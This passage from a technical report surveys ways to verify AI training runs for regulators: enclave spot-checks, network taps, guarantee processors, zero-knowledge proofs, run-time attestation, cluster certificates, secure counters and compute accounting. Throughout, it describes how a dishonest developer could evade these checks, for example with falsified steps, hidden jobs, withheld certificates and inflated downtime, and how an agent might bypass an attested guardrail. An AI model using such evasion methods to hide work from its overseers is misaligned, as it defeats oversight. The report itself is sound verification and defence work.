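The enclave and the GPU also round differently, so the enclave's check allows small differences. An attacker who controls the GPU could use this allowance to push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. To limit this, the enclave adds up the differences it finds in the checked steps and stops the run if the total grows too large.

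When the enclave had a 10% chance of checking each step, training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training across eight combinations of language model and task. Ge and colleagues estimate, from timing five steps, that training entirely inside the enclave would take 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. Raising the chance of a check to 15% increased the overhead to as much as 30.2%. Checks were much slower for an image classifier, and its overhead was 13.0% even when the enclave checked 2% of the steps.

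A single false result has a 10% chance of being checked. If the GPU submits 50 clearly false results, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 - 0.9^50, or 99.5%. Ge and colleagues calculated this figure and did not measure it.

They defend this limit by arguing that the company gains little from a few false steps. They tried three ways of steering the private model towards one trained without noise. With 50 falsified steps, performance rose by less than one point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth. This is reasonable evidence that a company seeking a more accurate model would gain little, but the company might have another aim. In their worst-case calculation, a company that directed its false steps at one person's record could multiply the privacy loss by hundreds.

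The tests used one GPU and models with up to roughly 350 million parameters. For the larger language models, training already sometimes had to wait for the enclave to finish its checks. A model with billions of parameters would need many more CPUs, or fewer checks.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Servers that train one model together exchange activations or gradients at every step, so a tap between them can collect evidence without relying on the chips to report it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could inspect the taps before installation and then compare the traffic with the declared job.

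Taps would also strengthen re-execution. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a Prover could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that its cluster never carried out. With a tap, the values from a rerun must also match the data that crossed the cable at the time.

But a tap between servers misses traffic between GPUs in the same server, which travels over NVLink, Nvidia's direct GPU-to-GPU connection. The example job used one GPU, so a tap would record none of its training.

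For large clusters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want a tap with a published, formally verified design that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and they list building one as an open problem. As a stopgap, they suggest network cards that attest their own firmware, but Nvidia's BlueField-3 card can hash only about 80 gigabits per second, which they call marginal for a cluster.

The Verifier would also have to interpret the copied data. Nvidia's communication library arranges data differently depending on its settings, and servers often send partly finished sums instead of complete gradients. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that Nvidia could document a fixed layout, or that others could maintain a modified version of the library. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

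### Guarantee processors

Petrie and Aarne propose putting the monitoring next to each AI chip, an approach they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A separate guarantee processor, whose published design outsiders can audit, would check the AI chip's data against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both would guard against physical tampering. If the Verifier only wants to check past jobs, the enclosure has to show signs of any tampering. If the developer also promises to obey limits in future, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently when somebody breaks in.

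In the version they consider most robust, the guarantee processor replaces the network card, so data passing between the chip and other servers has to go through it. The Verifier would then not have to trust the inside of the AI chip. Alternatively, the processor could plug into a spare slot in the server and read the GPU's memory directly. Unlike a network tap, this could cover a job that runs on a single GPU.

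However, direct reads of GPU memory conflict with attestation. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks other devices from reading this memory, so Nvidia might have to change the mode before a Verifier could use both methods. The data would also pass through other parts of the server, where a skilled attacker might falsify it.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. This would probably require add-on devices, because relying on new chips could take about 4 to 8 years. They estimate that building the hardware into new AI chips could take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips might remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. They mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but a processor that can inspect training data and enforce rules would be far more complex.

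### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

To make a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover writes the computation as a very large set of equations in which the weights and data are secret values. It then produces a short proof that it knows values that satisfy all the equations. The Verifier can check the proof quickly, and a Prover that did not do the computation has a negligible chance of producing one that passes.

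The difficulty is the time needed to produce the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list what earlier systems have achieved:

| System | What it proved | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | Running a finished model | 81 million parameters | About an hour |
| zkLLM | Running a finished model | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |

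At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a 3,000-step fine-tuning job would take almost nine days. Proof size is less of a problem, since zkLLM reports a proof of under 200 kilobytes for a 13-billion-parameter model.

These systems also replace the GPU's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. This is a serious drawback when the Verifier wants to know what happened in a particular training run.

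Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that a different design could work for the largest models. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a secret description of the model. During the run, the developer fixes the order of the arithmetic and publishes hashes of intermediate results, while taps record the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a step, and the developer reruns it on GPUs. The zero-knowledge proof checks only a random sample of the numbers from that step, in the GPU's own arithmetic.

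The sampling follows the same formula as before. If at least 1% of the numbers in a table are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has a probability of about 10^-20 of missing all the errors. Proving one complete step of a 405-billion-parameter model would still take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. The suggested plan for a run of 100,000 steps therefore includes only ten complete proofs and thousands of smaller ones. The proofs give very strong evidence about the parts the auditor picks, but a Prover that falsified one step would probably escape detection.

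The paper estimates that the design would slow training by 2% to 10%, produce proofs of about 200 kilobytes and take about 36 months to reach a deployable proof of concept, by mid-2029. Most of the slowdown comes from fixing the order of the arithmetic, which was measured on eight GPUs with a model less than a fiftieth of the size. The cost and size of the proofs have only been calculated, and nobody has yet run the complete system.

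The timetable also depends on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the backward pass that computes the gradients, was done correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite zkDL, an earlier system that proved training for image models with tens of millions of parameters, so they overstate the gap when they write in one place that nobody has done this for a model with even a million. No such proof exists yet for a language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, and they accept that failing to produce one would require a new protocol.

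The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights for each token. The design would therefore not cover some of the largest current models even if its developers met their timetable.

### How the routes compare with attestation

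| Route | What the Verifier must trust | What the Verifier learns | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from the enclave | The chips, their makers' keys and the measured software | Hashes, and any property that a checking program reports | Commercial hardware, with research prototypes for training on one GPU |
| Re-execution | The machine that repeats the work | Whether the results match, if an enclave or jointly guarded cluster repeats the work; the weights and data, if the Verifier does so itself | Prototypes for models with up to 14 billion parameters |
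| Taps and guarantee processors | The devices, their enclosures and whoever installed them | Copies or hashes of the traffic, or only the result of a check | Designs, and a prototype that measures power |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the proof software, plus the taps in the design for the largest models | The proved claim, and roughly how large the model is | Proofs of single fine-tuning steps, and an untested design for complete runs |

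Re-execution is the most practical of the outside checks today, and it works best alongside attestation. To repeat a job, the Verifier needs the exact code, settings, data and starting weights, all of which are identified by hashes in the workload certificate. Re-execution also protects against a certificate forged with a stolen signing key, because rerunning the declared job would not produce the declared weights. To pass this check, the forger would have to carry out the declared job as well, and accounting for the use of every chip could reveal the extra computing power required.

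## Whether a valid measurement shows what the job did

If the chips in the example job are genuine, their signing keys are still secret and every signature passes, the regulator knows which image started the job and which configuration file, dataset and starting weights the guest loaded. It still has to infer from those hashes what the job did. That inference can fail if somebody corrupted the software after launch, the job loaded more code later, approved code behaves differently on particular data, or the declared weights and data are not the ones that mattered.

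### Software that changes after launch

A launch measurement is evidence that the approved software started (launch-time integrity), but not that the software then stayed intact and kept following its own instructions (run-time integrity). *HPCCFA* (2026) points out that such a measurement cannot detect an attack on an enclave that is already running. For example, a bug can let a malicious input overwrite memory that it should never reach, and the program then misbehaves although every file still has its approved hash. This should worry a regulator more than a cloud customer, because a dishonest developer could leave such a bug in its code on purpose.

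One reply is control-flow attestation, in which a trusted component records the path a program takes through its instructions and the Verifier compares it with a map of permitted paths. Early systems sent a single hash of the whole path. According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), a Verifier can't feasibly recover a long path from its hash, so most newer systems send a full log of the path. A compromised machine might withhold the log, though a regulator could treat that as a failed check. The map is a harder problem because, if researchers build it by observing legitimate runs, it may be incomplete, and the Verifier may then reject a legitimate run.

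Training runs mostly on GPUs, where this kind of attestation is new. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Nvidia, describe what they believe is the first system to follow a program across both the CPU and the GPU. They write that existing GPU attestation checks programs only as they load. They reproduced a known attack that redirects a GPU program while it runs, and WarpGuard detected it.

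On a small Nvidia computer meant for robots, WarpGuard slowed eight inference jobs by factors of 15.5 to 120 when it recorded every block of instructions, and by 1.9 to 6.9 when it recorded only functions. Even a slowdown of 1.9 times would stretch a 30-day training run to 57 days. The map also can't include GPU programs that PyTorch compiles during the run. WarpGuard might suit a robot that always runs the same few models, but it is far from usable for large training jobs.

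### EXIA's record of every input

In *EXIA*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Huang, Kao and colleagues check the inputs a program receives instead of the path it takes through its code. They observe that memory corruption attacks begin with an input the user did not intend. If a program started in a known state and then received exactly the expected inputs in the expected order, no attacker can have inserted an input that triggers a bug. The program might still crash, but the cause would be a fault in its own code.

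Their AMD version divides the confidential virtual machine by privilege level. The recorder runs at level 0, the training program at level 2, and the guest operating system at level 3, where it cannot reach the program's memory. Each input goes through these steps:

1. The host passes the input to the recorder.
2. The recorder copies it into memory that the host can't change, hashes the copy and adds the hash to a chain like the one that measures training files.
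3. The recorder sets a flag to mark the input as new. The program reads the input only if the flag is on, then clears it, so the host can't replay old inputs.
4. After the run, the Verifier calculates the chain from its own copy of the inputs and compares the two results.

The recorder also adds replies from the operating system, such as the contents of a file, to the chain. It leaves out ordinary interruptions, after which the program resumes where it was, because the Verifier could never predict them. The recorder hashes each input before the program sees it, so an input that takes over the program is already in the chain, and the program lacks the privilege to erase it.

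On an AMD server, EXIA increased the training time of two image classifiers, LeNet-5 by 0.80% to 5.89% and AlexNet by 0.44% to 4.72%. The overhead was lowest with large batches. EXIA added 0.47% to the training time of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, but that test ran on an emulated RISC-V processor with a different kind of enclave. Neither set-up included a GPU.

Larger files might add more overhead than these percentages suggest. The AMD version took 1.51 milliseconds to hash each 4-kilobyte page, so hashing the 15 gigabytes of Llama weights for the example job would take about an hour and a half. That is very slow for a modern processor, so better engineering could probably remove most of the delay. Huang and colleagues propose parallel hashing or dedicated hardware.

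The more basic limit is that the Verifier must know the inputs. That is possible with a public dataset such as alpaca-cleaned. With a secret one, a checking program in another enclave might recompute the chain for the regulator, although Huang and colleagues did not test that. EXIA protects against a host that tampers with the inputs, but not against a developer whose declared dataset was malicious from the start, because the chain would still match. Side channels and physical attacks are outside its scope.

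### Code and settings that load later

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes launch measurement as limiting because the guest keeps loading drivers and programs after it starts. The natural solution is to measure everything the guest loads and refuse anything unmeasured.

Linux already has a tool for taking the measurements, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). *Attestable Audit* (2026), a different paper from *Attestable Audits*, explains that IMA logs each file's path and hash, and that the Verifier checks this log against a protected register before judging each entry by its own policy. But IMA runs in the guest's kernel, as does the component that measures machine-learning programs in *EnclaveX* (2026). An attacker who took over the kernel could falsify later entries.

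*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) moves the decision about whether a file may run as code to privilege level 0 on AMD hardware. Whenever Linux is about to let a file run, it calls a monitor at that level. The monitor hashes the file's executable parts, compares the hashes with a signed policy and returns yes or no. It also keeps a log that the guest can't rewrite.

Starting a 4-kilobyte program took about 1.1 times as long as usual, and starting a 1-megabyte program took up to 9.19 times as long. This would hardly matter for a training job, which starts few programs and then runs for hours or weeks. A greater concern is that Mao and Chang assume the kernel passes every request to the monitor. If the kernel doesn't pass one on, the monitor can't check the code involved.

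PS-UIE also leaves out much of what defines a training job. It checks compiled programs and libraries, but not Python training scripts, which an approved interpreter reads as text, or GPU programs, which the CPU handles as data. A Verifier would have to measure both separately. PS-UIE blocks CPU code that a program generates in memory without a backing file, a technique some software uses to run faster.

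For the example job, a strict rule would forbid downloads after launch, fix library versions, and require the developer to compile GPU programs in advance and put them in the image. Developers would lose some speed and convenience. A looser rule could accept GPU programs that a measured compiler produces inside the enclave from measured source code. The Verifier would then have to trust the compiler, which seems a reasonable tradeoff if many developers use the same one.

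### Approved code and particular data

Even if the software stays intact and the guest measures every file, the program may contain a branch that ordinary data never triggers. The program's hash is the same whether or not that branch runs, so someone has to read the code to find it.

Baker and colleagues think checking a finished run for hidden behaviour is easier than searching for backdoors in general. An auditor who approves software for public release has to consider every input it might receive, whereas a Verifier of a finished run needs to know only that hidden behaviour did not appear often on the inputs the run used, which it can check by rerunning a sample of them. They also suggest having an AI model inspect the code. That would save labour, but the Verifier would need to know how often the model misses hidden behaviour.

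A restricted interface like AIBoMGen's leaves less code to read. Ge and colleagues' design has a similar effect because it keeps the optimizer, which updates the weights, inside the enclave.

The data needs its own audit. Baker and colleagues list several checks:

- comparing how often each token appears with what is normal for that type of text
- tracing a random sample of records to a public dataset or an outside supplier
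- measuring how well an existing model predicts the data
- asking an AI model to look for anything suspicious

Each can fail. A supplier may be dishonest, and data from another model raises the question of how that model produced it.

Tests on the finished model can catch some of what these audits miss, but small additions of harmful data are hard to find by any method. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) discusses a protocol by Choi and colleagues for proving that a model's weights came from a stated dataset. Its designers concede that it may miss small additions of the kind that plant backdoors. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a method for proving, with formal guarantees, that a run did not use certain data, whereas statistical methods can usually show only that a run did use it. The method could help a regulator with a list of forbidden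 material, but the regulator would still not know whether the remaining data was harmless.

### Proving that a safeguard ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* shows most clearly the difference between running a program and achieving its purpose. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's inputs and outputs and blocks the unsafe ones. The researchers wanted users to be able to confirm that an agent's developer had run the guardrail it advertised. They put an open-source guardrail in an AWS Nitro enclave, which measured it at launch, and loaded the developer's private agent afterwards. For each answer, the enclave signed the guardrail's measurement together with a hash of the request and the answer.

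Verification caught all 10 attempts to use modified guardrail code, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered answers. Running in the enclave increased response times by 34% on average, and each attestation took another tenth of a second.

The guardrail worked much less well. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, found only 54% of the unsafe examples in a test set, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A user could therefore hold a valid proof for an unsafe answer that the guardrail had let through. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and find ways to fool it. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered the program that called the classifier but not the classifier itself. The researchers let the Verifier decide whether to trust such services, and they warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

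The agent posed another problem because the enclave never measured it. If the agent could run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest accepting only prompts from the developer at that stage, and no executable code.

A training certificate has the same weakness. It might show that a filter for harmful text processed all 52,000 records in alpaca-cleaned. If the filter did only as well as Llama Guard did in this test, it would leave 46% of the harmful records in place, and the certificate would still be valid. A regulator that requires a filter therefore needs to know the filter's error rate as well as its hash.

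### Whether the declared weights and data are the real ones

A hash can verify a file's contents but not how the job uses the file. A developer could declare one set of weights or data while the computation effectively relies on another set disguised as something else. The RAND protocol's checks on data movement and code structure are meant to address this problem, but Baker and colleagues list the central part of the problem as unsolved.

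They also collect statistical signs of honest training, several of them from Choi and colleagues. A model has usually memorized its most recent training data better than older data. Its weights rarely jump suddenly, and its performance tends to improve at a roughly predictable rate as computation increases. If the Verifier swaps out part of the data and reruns a segment, the result should change in the expected way. The Verifier can also require that the starting weights and the order of the data come from a random source that the developer doesn't control, which defeats any trick that depends on choosing the order.

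Together these checks would make deception harder, but nobody has shown that they are enough. Baker and colleagues call the approach heuristic and say that experimental tests have been limited. The predictable rates are imprecise and may hold only for familiar kinds of training, so a developer using a new method might be wrongly suspected of cheating. Some checks are also of little use for fine-tuning. The example job starts from an already trained Llama model, so only the small set of LoRA parameters could start from random values.

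### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts are the training data, so most of the dataset does not exist when the job starts. Reuel and colleagues note that Choi and colleagues' protocol does not apply here because it needs the full data beforehand. The Verifier also can't shuffle the data in advance, because each new version of the model produces more of it. Baker and colleagues suggest instead checking how the job generates the data.

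How hard it is to show what a job did depends on where its tasks run. If a model practises mathematics problems inside the enclave and a measured program compares its answers with a list, the files the guest has measured determine the result, apart from random choices and rounding. If the model searches the web, or another company's model scores its answers, new inputs arrive throughout the run and nobody can calculate a reference value for them in advance. The guest can hash each reply, and a secure connection can show which service sent it, but neither shows what software produced it.

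A single attempt can contain segments from several versions of the model. *RollVerify* (2026) describes a system that stops generating once enough attempts have finished, saves the unfinished ones, updates the weights and later resumes them. In such a system, recording a single version number per attempt would be wrong.

Developers may also change the mix of tasks or the scoring rules partway through. An attestation of such a run would need at least these entries:

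| What to record | When it becomes known |
|---|---|
| Starting weights, set of tasks and rule for choosing among them | Before launch |
| Scoring program, including any model that judges answers | Before launch, and again after each change |
| Sampling settings and random seeds | Before launch or during the run |
| Version of the weights behind each segment of each attempt | During the run |
| Replies from tools and outside services, with the source of each | During the run |
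| Score of each attempt, and which attempts each update used | During the run |
| Hash of the weights after each update | During the run |
| Every change that staff make, and when it took effect | During the run |

Researchers have built a way to check which version of the weights was used. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes training in which outside participants generate the attempts, so the organisers need to know that nobody used an old or altered model. For each token, the system condenses the 32 largest of the model's internal values into a 4-byte sketch. A validator compares the sketches with those expected from the correct version, allowing for small differences between types of hardware. The sketches for a billion tokens would take up a manageable 4 gigabytes or so.

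This check could fill in one row of the table, but it would not show that the scores were genuine or that the tasks were the declared ones. Even with a complete log, someone would still have to judge what the scoring program rewards, since a measured scorer can encourage harmful behaviour as reliably as useful behaviour. Reuel and colleagues also list as an open question what a register of changing AI systems should contain and how anyone could verify it.

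### Tests on real training code

Most published tests have examined the easier half of the problem. Huang and colleagues used two short programs with known types of bug, and Proof-of-Guardrail reports tests with altered code, signatures and answers. These tests confirm that hashing and signing work, but they don't show whether an auditor can find a deliberate change in a large AI company's training code.

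Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects followed by red-teaming, in which skilled attackers try to defeat a system, before manufacturers adopt a design widely. They suggest using intelligence agencies or an international competition for the red-teaming. A useful trial would use a developer's real code and data, and the red team would plant changes in some of the runs. The auditors would receive the attestations without being told which runs had been changed. The organisers would then count the planted changes the auditors missed and the unchanged runs they rejected.

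The trial would need about 300 planted changes, and the auditors would have to catch all of them, to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for sampled training segments. The result would apply only to changes like the ones the red team thought of.

The runs should include GPU programs that PyTorch compiles during the run, because existing run-time checks handle them poorly. Some runs should use reinforcement learning with outside tools, and their logs should contain altered scores and attempts generated with undeclared weights for the auditors to find. The organisers should also time the audits, because a three-month review would be little use for code that the developer changes every day.

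## Whether the check covers every chip and every run

An auditor who catches every change planted in the runs under review could still miss a chip that worked on one of those runs but doesn't appear in the evidence, or a whole run that the developer never mentioned. These gaps matter little for the example job, which used one GPU for an afternoon, but they matter for a developer with thousands of GPUs that run different jobs from week to week.

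### Protecting the links between GPUs

When several GPUs train one model, the links between them also need protection. The H100's encrypted connection to the CPU is enough for a confidential job on one GPU, but O'Gara and colleagues expected that larger jobs would also need encryption hardware in the NVLink ports. Without that hardware, every chip in the job could produce a valid report while someone with access to the links read the gradients or perhaps altered them.

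Blackwell added this protection within a server. Nvidia says its HGX B200 and HGX B300 systems support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs, with encrypted NVLink. Asad and Grunseid have trained models on eight B200s in this mode. Ansari repeated an older report's claim that confidential computing could not support jobs on more than one GPU, but that is no longer true within a single server.

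Rack-scale systems join the GPUs of many servers through one NVLink network. Nvidia's statement covers at most eight GPUs and does not mention these systems, and Asad and Grunseid tested a single server. A Verifier checking a rack-scale machine should ask Nvidia exactly which links it encrypts and attests in that product, rather than assume that the eight-GPU guarantee applies.

Claims that GPU memory is encrypted also need care. Asad and Grunseid write that data stay encrypted there, but they did not test this. Nvidia's description of confidential computing on Blackwell covers the signing key, attestation and encrypted NVLink, but not GPU memory encryption. On the H100, as described earlier, a firewall protects data that the GPU holds in decrypted form.

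### Joining many enclaves into one job

If a cluster has 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers, with one confidential virtual machine per server, the Verifier receives 128 CPU reports and 1,024 GPU reports. Software in each virtual machine can tie its eight GPU reports to its CPU report, as it would for a single GPU, but nothing yet ties the servers to one another. The reports could come from 128 separate jobs, or from one job that also used a 129th server.

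Baker and colleagues consider a Prover that mixes approved chips with chips that do not follow the protocol. The unapproved chips could pass data around without logging it, or an unapproved CPU could send unlogged instructions to an approved GPU. Their remedy is for each chip to check that its peers run the required software, which a peer shows with a certificate signed by the Verifier. Combined with ordinary attestation, this could work as follows:

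1. The Verifier checks each server's reports and signs a certificate for a public key whose private half stays inside that server's enclave.
2. When two servers connect, each presents its certificate and signs a fresh nonce to prove that it holds the private key.
3. The servers agree on session keys and encrypt everything they exchange. A server refuses any peer without a valid certificate.
4. The CPU that coordinates the job records the identity of every chip and includes the list in the workload certificate.

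If every server had to appraise every other server's full reports, 8,128 pairs of servers would have to check each other. With certificates from the Verifier, a server needs to check only one signature and one nonce for each peer it connects to.

The encryption also protects the connection after it is made, because a machine that took over the cable would not have the session keys. Baker and colleagues mention repeated challenges, electronic measurements and tamper-evident cameras as other ways to confirm that a connection has not changed.

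The coordinator's list is reliable only if the software on the other servers is too, because no single hardware component can monitor the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a CPU can detect only its own network interfaces, and a switch only the devices plugged into it. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but the operator runs it and might tamper with it. The measured software on all 128 servers must therefore include the rule against unapproved peers.

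A dishonest developer might need to compromise only a few chips to hide a large training job. In data-parallel training, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model, trains on its own share of the data and exchanges averaged gradients with the other groups. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a handful of compromised devices could pass those averages between two clusters that the developer had declared separate. The certificates would then show two modest jobs instead of one large one.

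### Replacing failed chips

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit which chips can work together. One is a fixed set, in which each chip may connect at high speed only to the other chips in its pod, and the pod has a slow connection to everything else. The chips stop working if they detect an extra member. A Verifier can check this easily because the list of members never changes.

Chips fail, at a rate that O'Gara and colleagues call "non-negligible" in large clusters without giving a figure. If each chip had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, a cluster of 1,024 would lose about ten, and the chance that every chip on the original list still worked at the end of the month would be about 1 in 30,000. The pod shrinks with every failure unless somebody can change the list, but an attacker may be able to use the same procedure to add chips. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how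 to make replacement secure.

An alternative is an adjustable cap on the number of peers each chip accepts. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and connects only to authenticated peers, and only a trusted party such as a regulator can raise the cap. If a chip fails, a replacement takes its place. But a cap of 1,024 only limits how many chips could have taken part, so the workload certificate still needs a list of the chips that did.

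A dated list of the GPUs that left and joined would probably be enough for a record of training. It might show that one GPU left at step 41,200 and its replacement passed attestation and joined at the same step. Training normally resumes from a checkpoint after a failure, so the record should also contain the checkpoint's hash from before and after the interruption. Otherwise the developer could use a real or staged failure to swap the weights. The remaining servers should also change their session keys, in case the chip that left still works.

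### What the protection costs

Most published figures for how much confidential computing slows GPUs come from inference, and they are much lower than the figures for training. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced throughput on the H100 by 4% to 8%. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of the unprotected speed on the newer B300, though its own results include losses of up to 7.5%. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential AI and so have a commercial interest in the technology, tested both inference and training on one server with eight B200s and Intel TDX, running each job with the protection on and off.

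| Job | Hardware | Cost of the protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a dense model with 41 billion parameters, in bfloat16 | Eight B200s | 13% more time per step (15.8 seconds, up from 13.95) | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training the same model in FP8, an 8-bit format | Eight B200s | 24% more time per step (18.0 seconds, up from 14.5) | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters | Eight B200s | 11% more time per step (2.40 seconds, up from 2.16) | Asad and Grunseid |
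| Inference with a 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, after tuning | Eight B200s | About 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference with a 397-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | HGX B300 | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput | Nvidia |

At 13%, a training run that would have taken 30 days takes 34.

Training loses more performance because the GPUs exchange more data. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time for each user, and the small transfers mostly overlap with reading from memory. Training sends whole batches through the layers, as does reading a user's prompt. Asad and Grunseid's inference results fit this explanation. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14.4% when the answers were 256 tokens long and 1.1% when they were 2,048.

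They attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but this doesn't quite fit their measurements. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by at most 18%. Even a job that only moved data would take about 22% longer, which is less than the 24% they measured for FP8. Other delays probably contributed. A small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7, and each command from the CPU took at least 12 microseconds longer.

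The FP8 result is also a poor guide to other FP8 runs, because developers use FP8 to save time and here it was slower than bfloat16 even with the protection off.

None of these tests involved more than one server. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks it, so data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to that CPU's GPU. In one of their tests, the encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second. Elsewhere they give 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection, and they do not explain why the two encrypted figures differ.

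As a rough estimate, if many servers trained copies of the 41-billion-parameter model, each GPU would hold about 10 gigabytes of gradients in a 16-bit format. With a common method of averaging them, each GPU would send about 20 gigabytes and receive the same amount. For every training step of about 16 seconds, the transfer would take 2 seconds in each direction at 10 gigabytes per second, or nearly 6 seconds at 3.5 gigabytes per second. Software can overlap some of the transfer with arithmetic, so the real delay might be smaller, but someone needs to measure it before a government asks developers to train this way.

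A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually remove the detour by letting a confidential virtual machine connect securely to a GPU and a network card, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. Asad and Grunseid also did not measure how long attestation or virtual machine start-up takes, although a cluster that replaces chips has to repeat attestation throughout a run.

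Nvidia disables detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode because timing information could leak secrets, so engineers would have to tune their code with that mode off.

### Why a genuine certificate does not reveal a hidden one

Suppose a cluster trains a declared model for three weeks and an undeclared one for the rest of the month. The developer gives the regulator the certificate for the declared model and deletes the other certificate. The certificate the regulator receives is genuine and lists every chip in the job, but it doesn't cover what those chips did the following week. A nonce doesn't help, because it shows only that a report is recent, not that no other reports exist.

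Baker and colleagues offer four ways to detect a missing certificate: secure counters, continuous power, compute accounting and offline licensing. In their protocol, approved system software creates a certificate for every job, and the Prover cannot switch that software off. On existing Nvidia GPUs, by contrast, confidential mode is a setting, which Asad and Grunseid turned off for half of their runs. A job that runs with it off produces no confidential-mode evidence for the Prover to withhold.

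Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances with every clock cycle in which the chip runs without approved software. They also suggest that the Verifier send queries at random times and require a quick signed answer. Such queries may be impossible if the cluster's owner keeps it disconnected from outside networks for security.

### Secure counters and continuous power

A secure counter records how many certificates a chip has generated or begun. If the chip signs a count of 41 in July and 47 in August, the developer must produce six certificates for that period. The Verifier supplies a nonce each time, so the developer can't present an old count. The count has to rise when a job starts, because the developer could otherwise keep a job out of the count by cutting the power just before it finished.

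The counter must keep its value without power and never decrease. O'Gara and colleagues suggest flash memory, but writing to it is slow and gradually wears it out. Fuses that the chip burns one by one can't be reset, but a chip has room for only a limited number, so they are better suited to counting rare events, such as the start of a training job, than arithmetic operations. An attacker might also cut the power while the chip is saving a new value, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that stores enough energy to finish the write.

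In a cluster, the chips' counters can be checked against one another. If each certificate lists the chips that took part in a job, a chip's count should equal the number of certificates that list it, so a missing certificate for a job on all 1,024 GPUs would leave 1,024 counters one too high. A developer could hide a job on a few chips by destroying them and reporting a failure, because a broken chip can no longer sign its count. Hiding a large run this way would require destroying most of the cluster.

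A counter doesn't measure a job's size. A two-minute test that crashed counts as much as a month of training, so an honest developer has to keep the certificate for every failed attempt.

The certificates could instead stay in the chip's ordinary memory, as long as the chip never loses power. To check that it hasn't lost power, the Verifier sends the chip an encrypted password at startup and asks for it back later. A chip that has restarted no longer has the password. The system software could also record how long the chip has been running.

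This needs no special storage, but a restart erases the evidence even if the developer didn't intend that. Servers restart for repairs and software updates, and Asad and Grunseid had to reboot theirs between runs to get reliable timings. With 128 servers, the Verifier would see many innocent restarts and would need another way to find out what each server had done before restarting.

### Compute accounting

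Compute accounting compares the work that the chips could have done with the work that the certificates explain. Suppose that the cluster of 1,024 GPUs was available for 30 days, and that the developer's certificates cover 640,000 GPU-hours. The Verifier allows 5% for downtime:

```
Available:        1,024 GPUs × 30 days × 24 hours = 737,280 GPU-hours
Downtime:         5% of 737,280                   =  36,864
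To be explained:  737,280 - 36,864                = 700,416
Certificates:                                       640,000
Unexplained:      700,416 - 640,000               =  60,416
```

The missing hours are equivalent to running the whole cluster for 59 hours, or 84 of its GPUs for the month. If the GPUs were B200s each performing about 550 trillion operations per second, the speed Asad and Grunseid measured for their 41-billion-parameter model in bfloat16, they could perform roughly 1.2 × 10^23 operations in that time. That is about 1% of the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a developer could hide a substantial fine-tuning job in the gap, but not the training of a model above the threshold. A developer with 100,000 such GPUs and the same proportion of missing hours could cross the threshold using one month's missing hours.

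A gap is a reason to ask questions and does not prove that the developer broke a rule. The GPUs may have been idle, or more of them may have failed than the Verifier expected. The result also depends heavily on the allowance:

| Allowance for downtime | Unexplained GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97,280 |
| 5% | 60,416 |
| 10% | 23,552 |
| 13.2% | About 0 |

A developer that wants to hide a run would therefore claim a lot of downtime. The Verifier should base the downtime allowance on evidence such as repair records or readings from an electricity meter on each server. Baker and colleagues suggest using such meters to measure how long chips were active. If the true downtime was 1%, a 5% allowance would leave the developer more than 29,000 GPU-hours to use as it likes.

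### What else the Verifier must know

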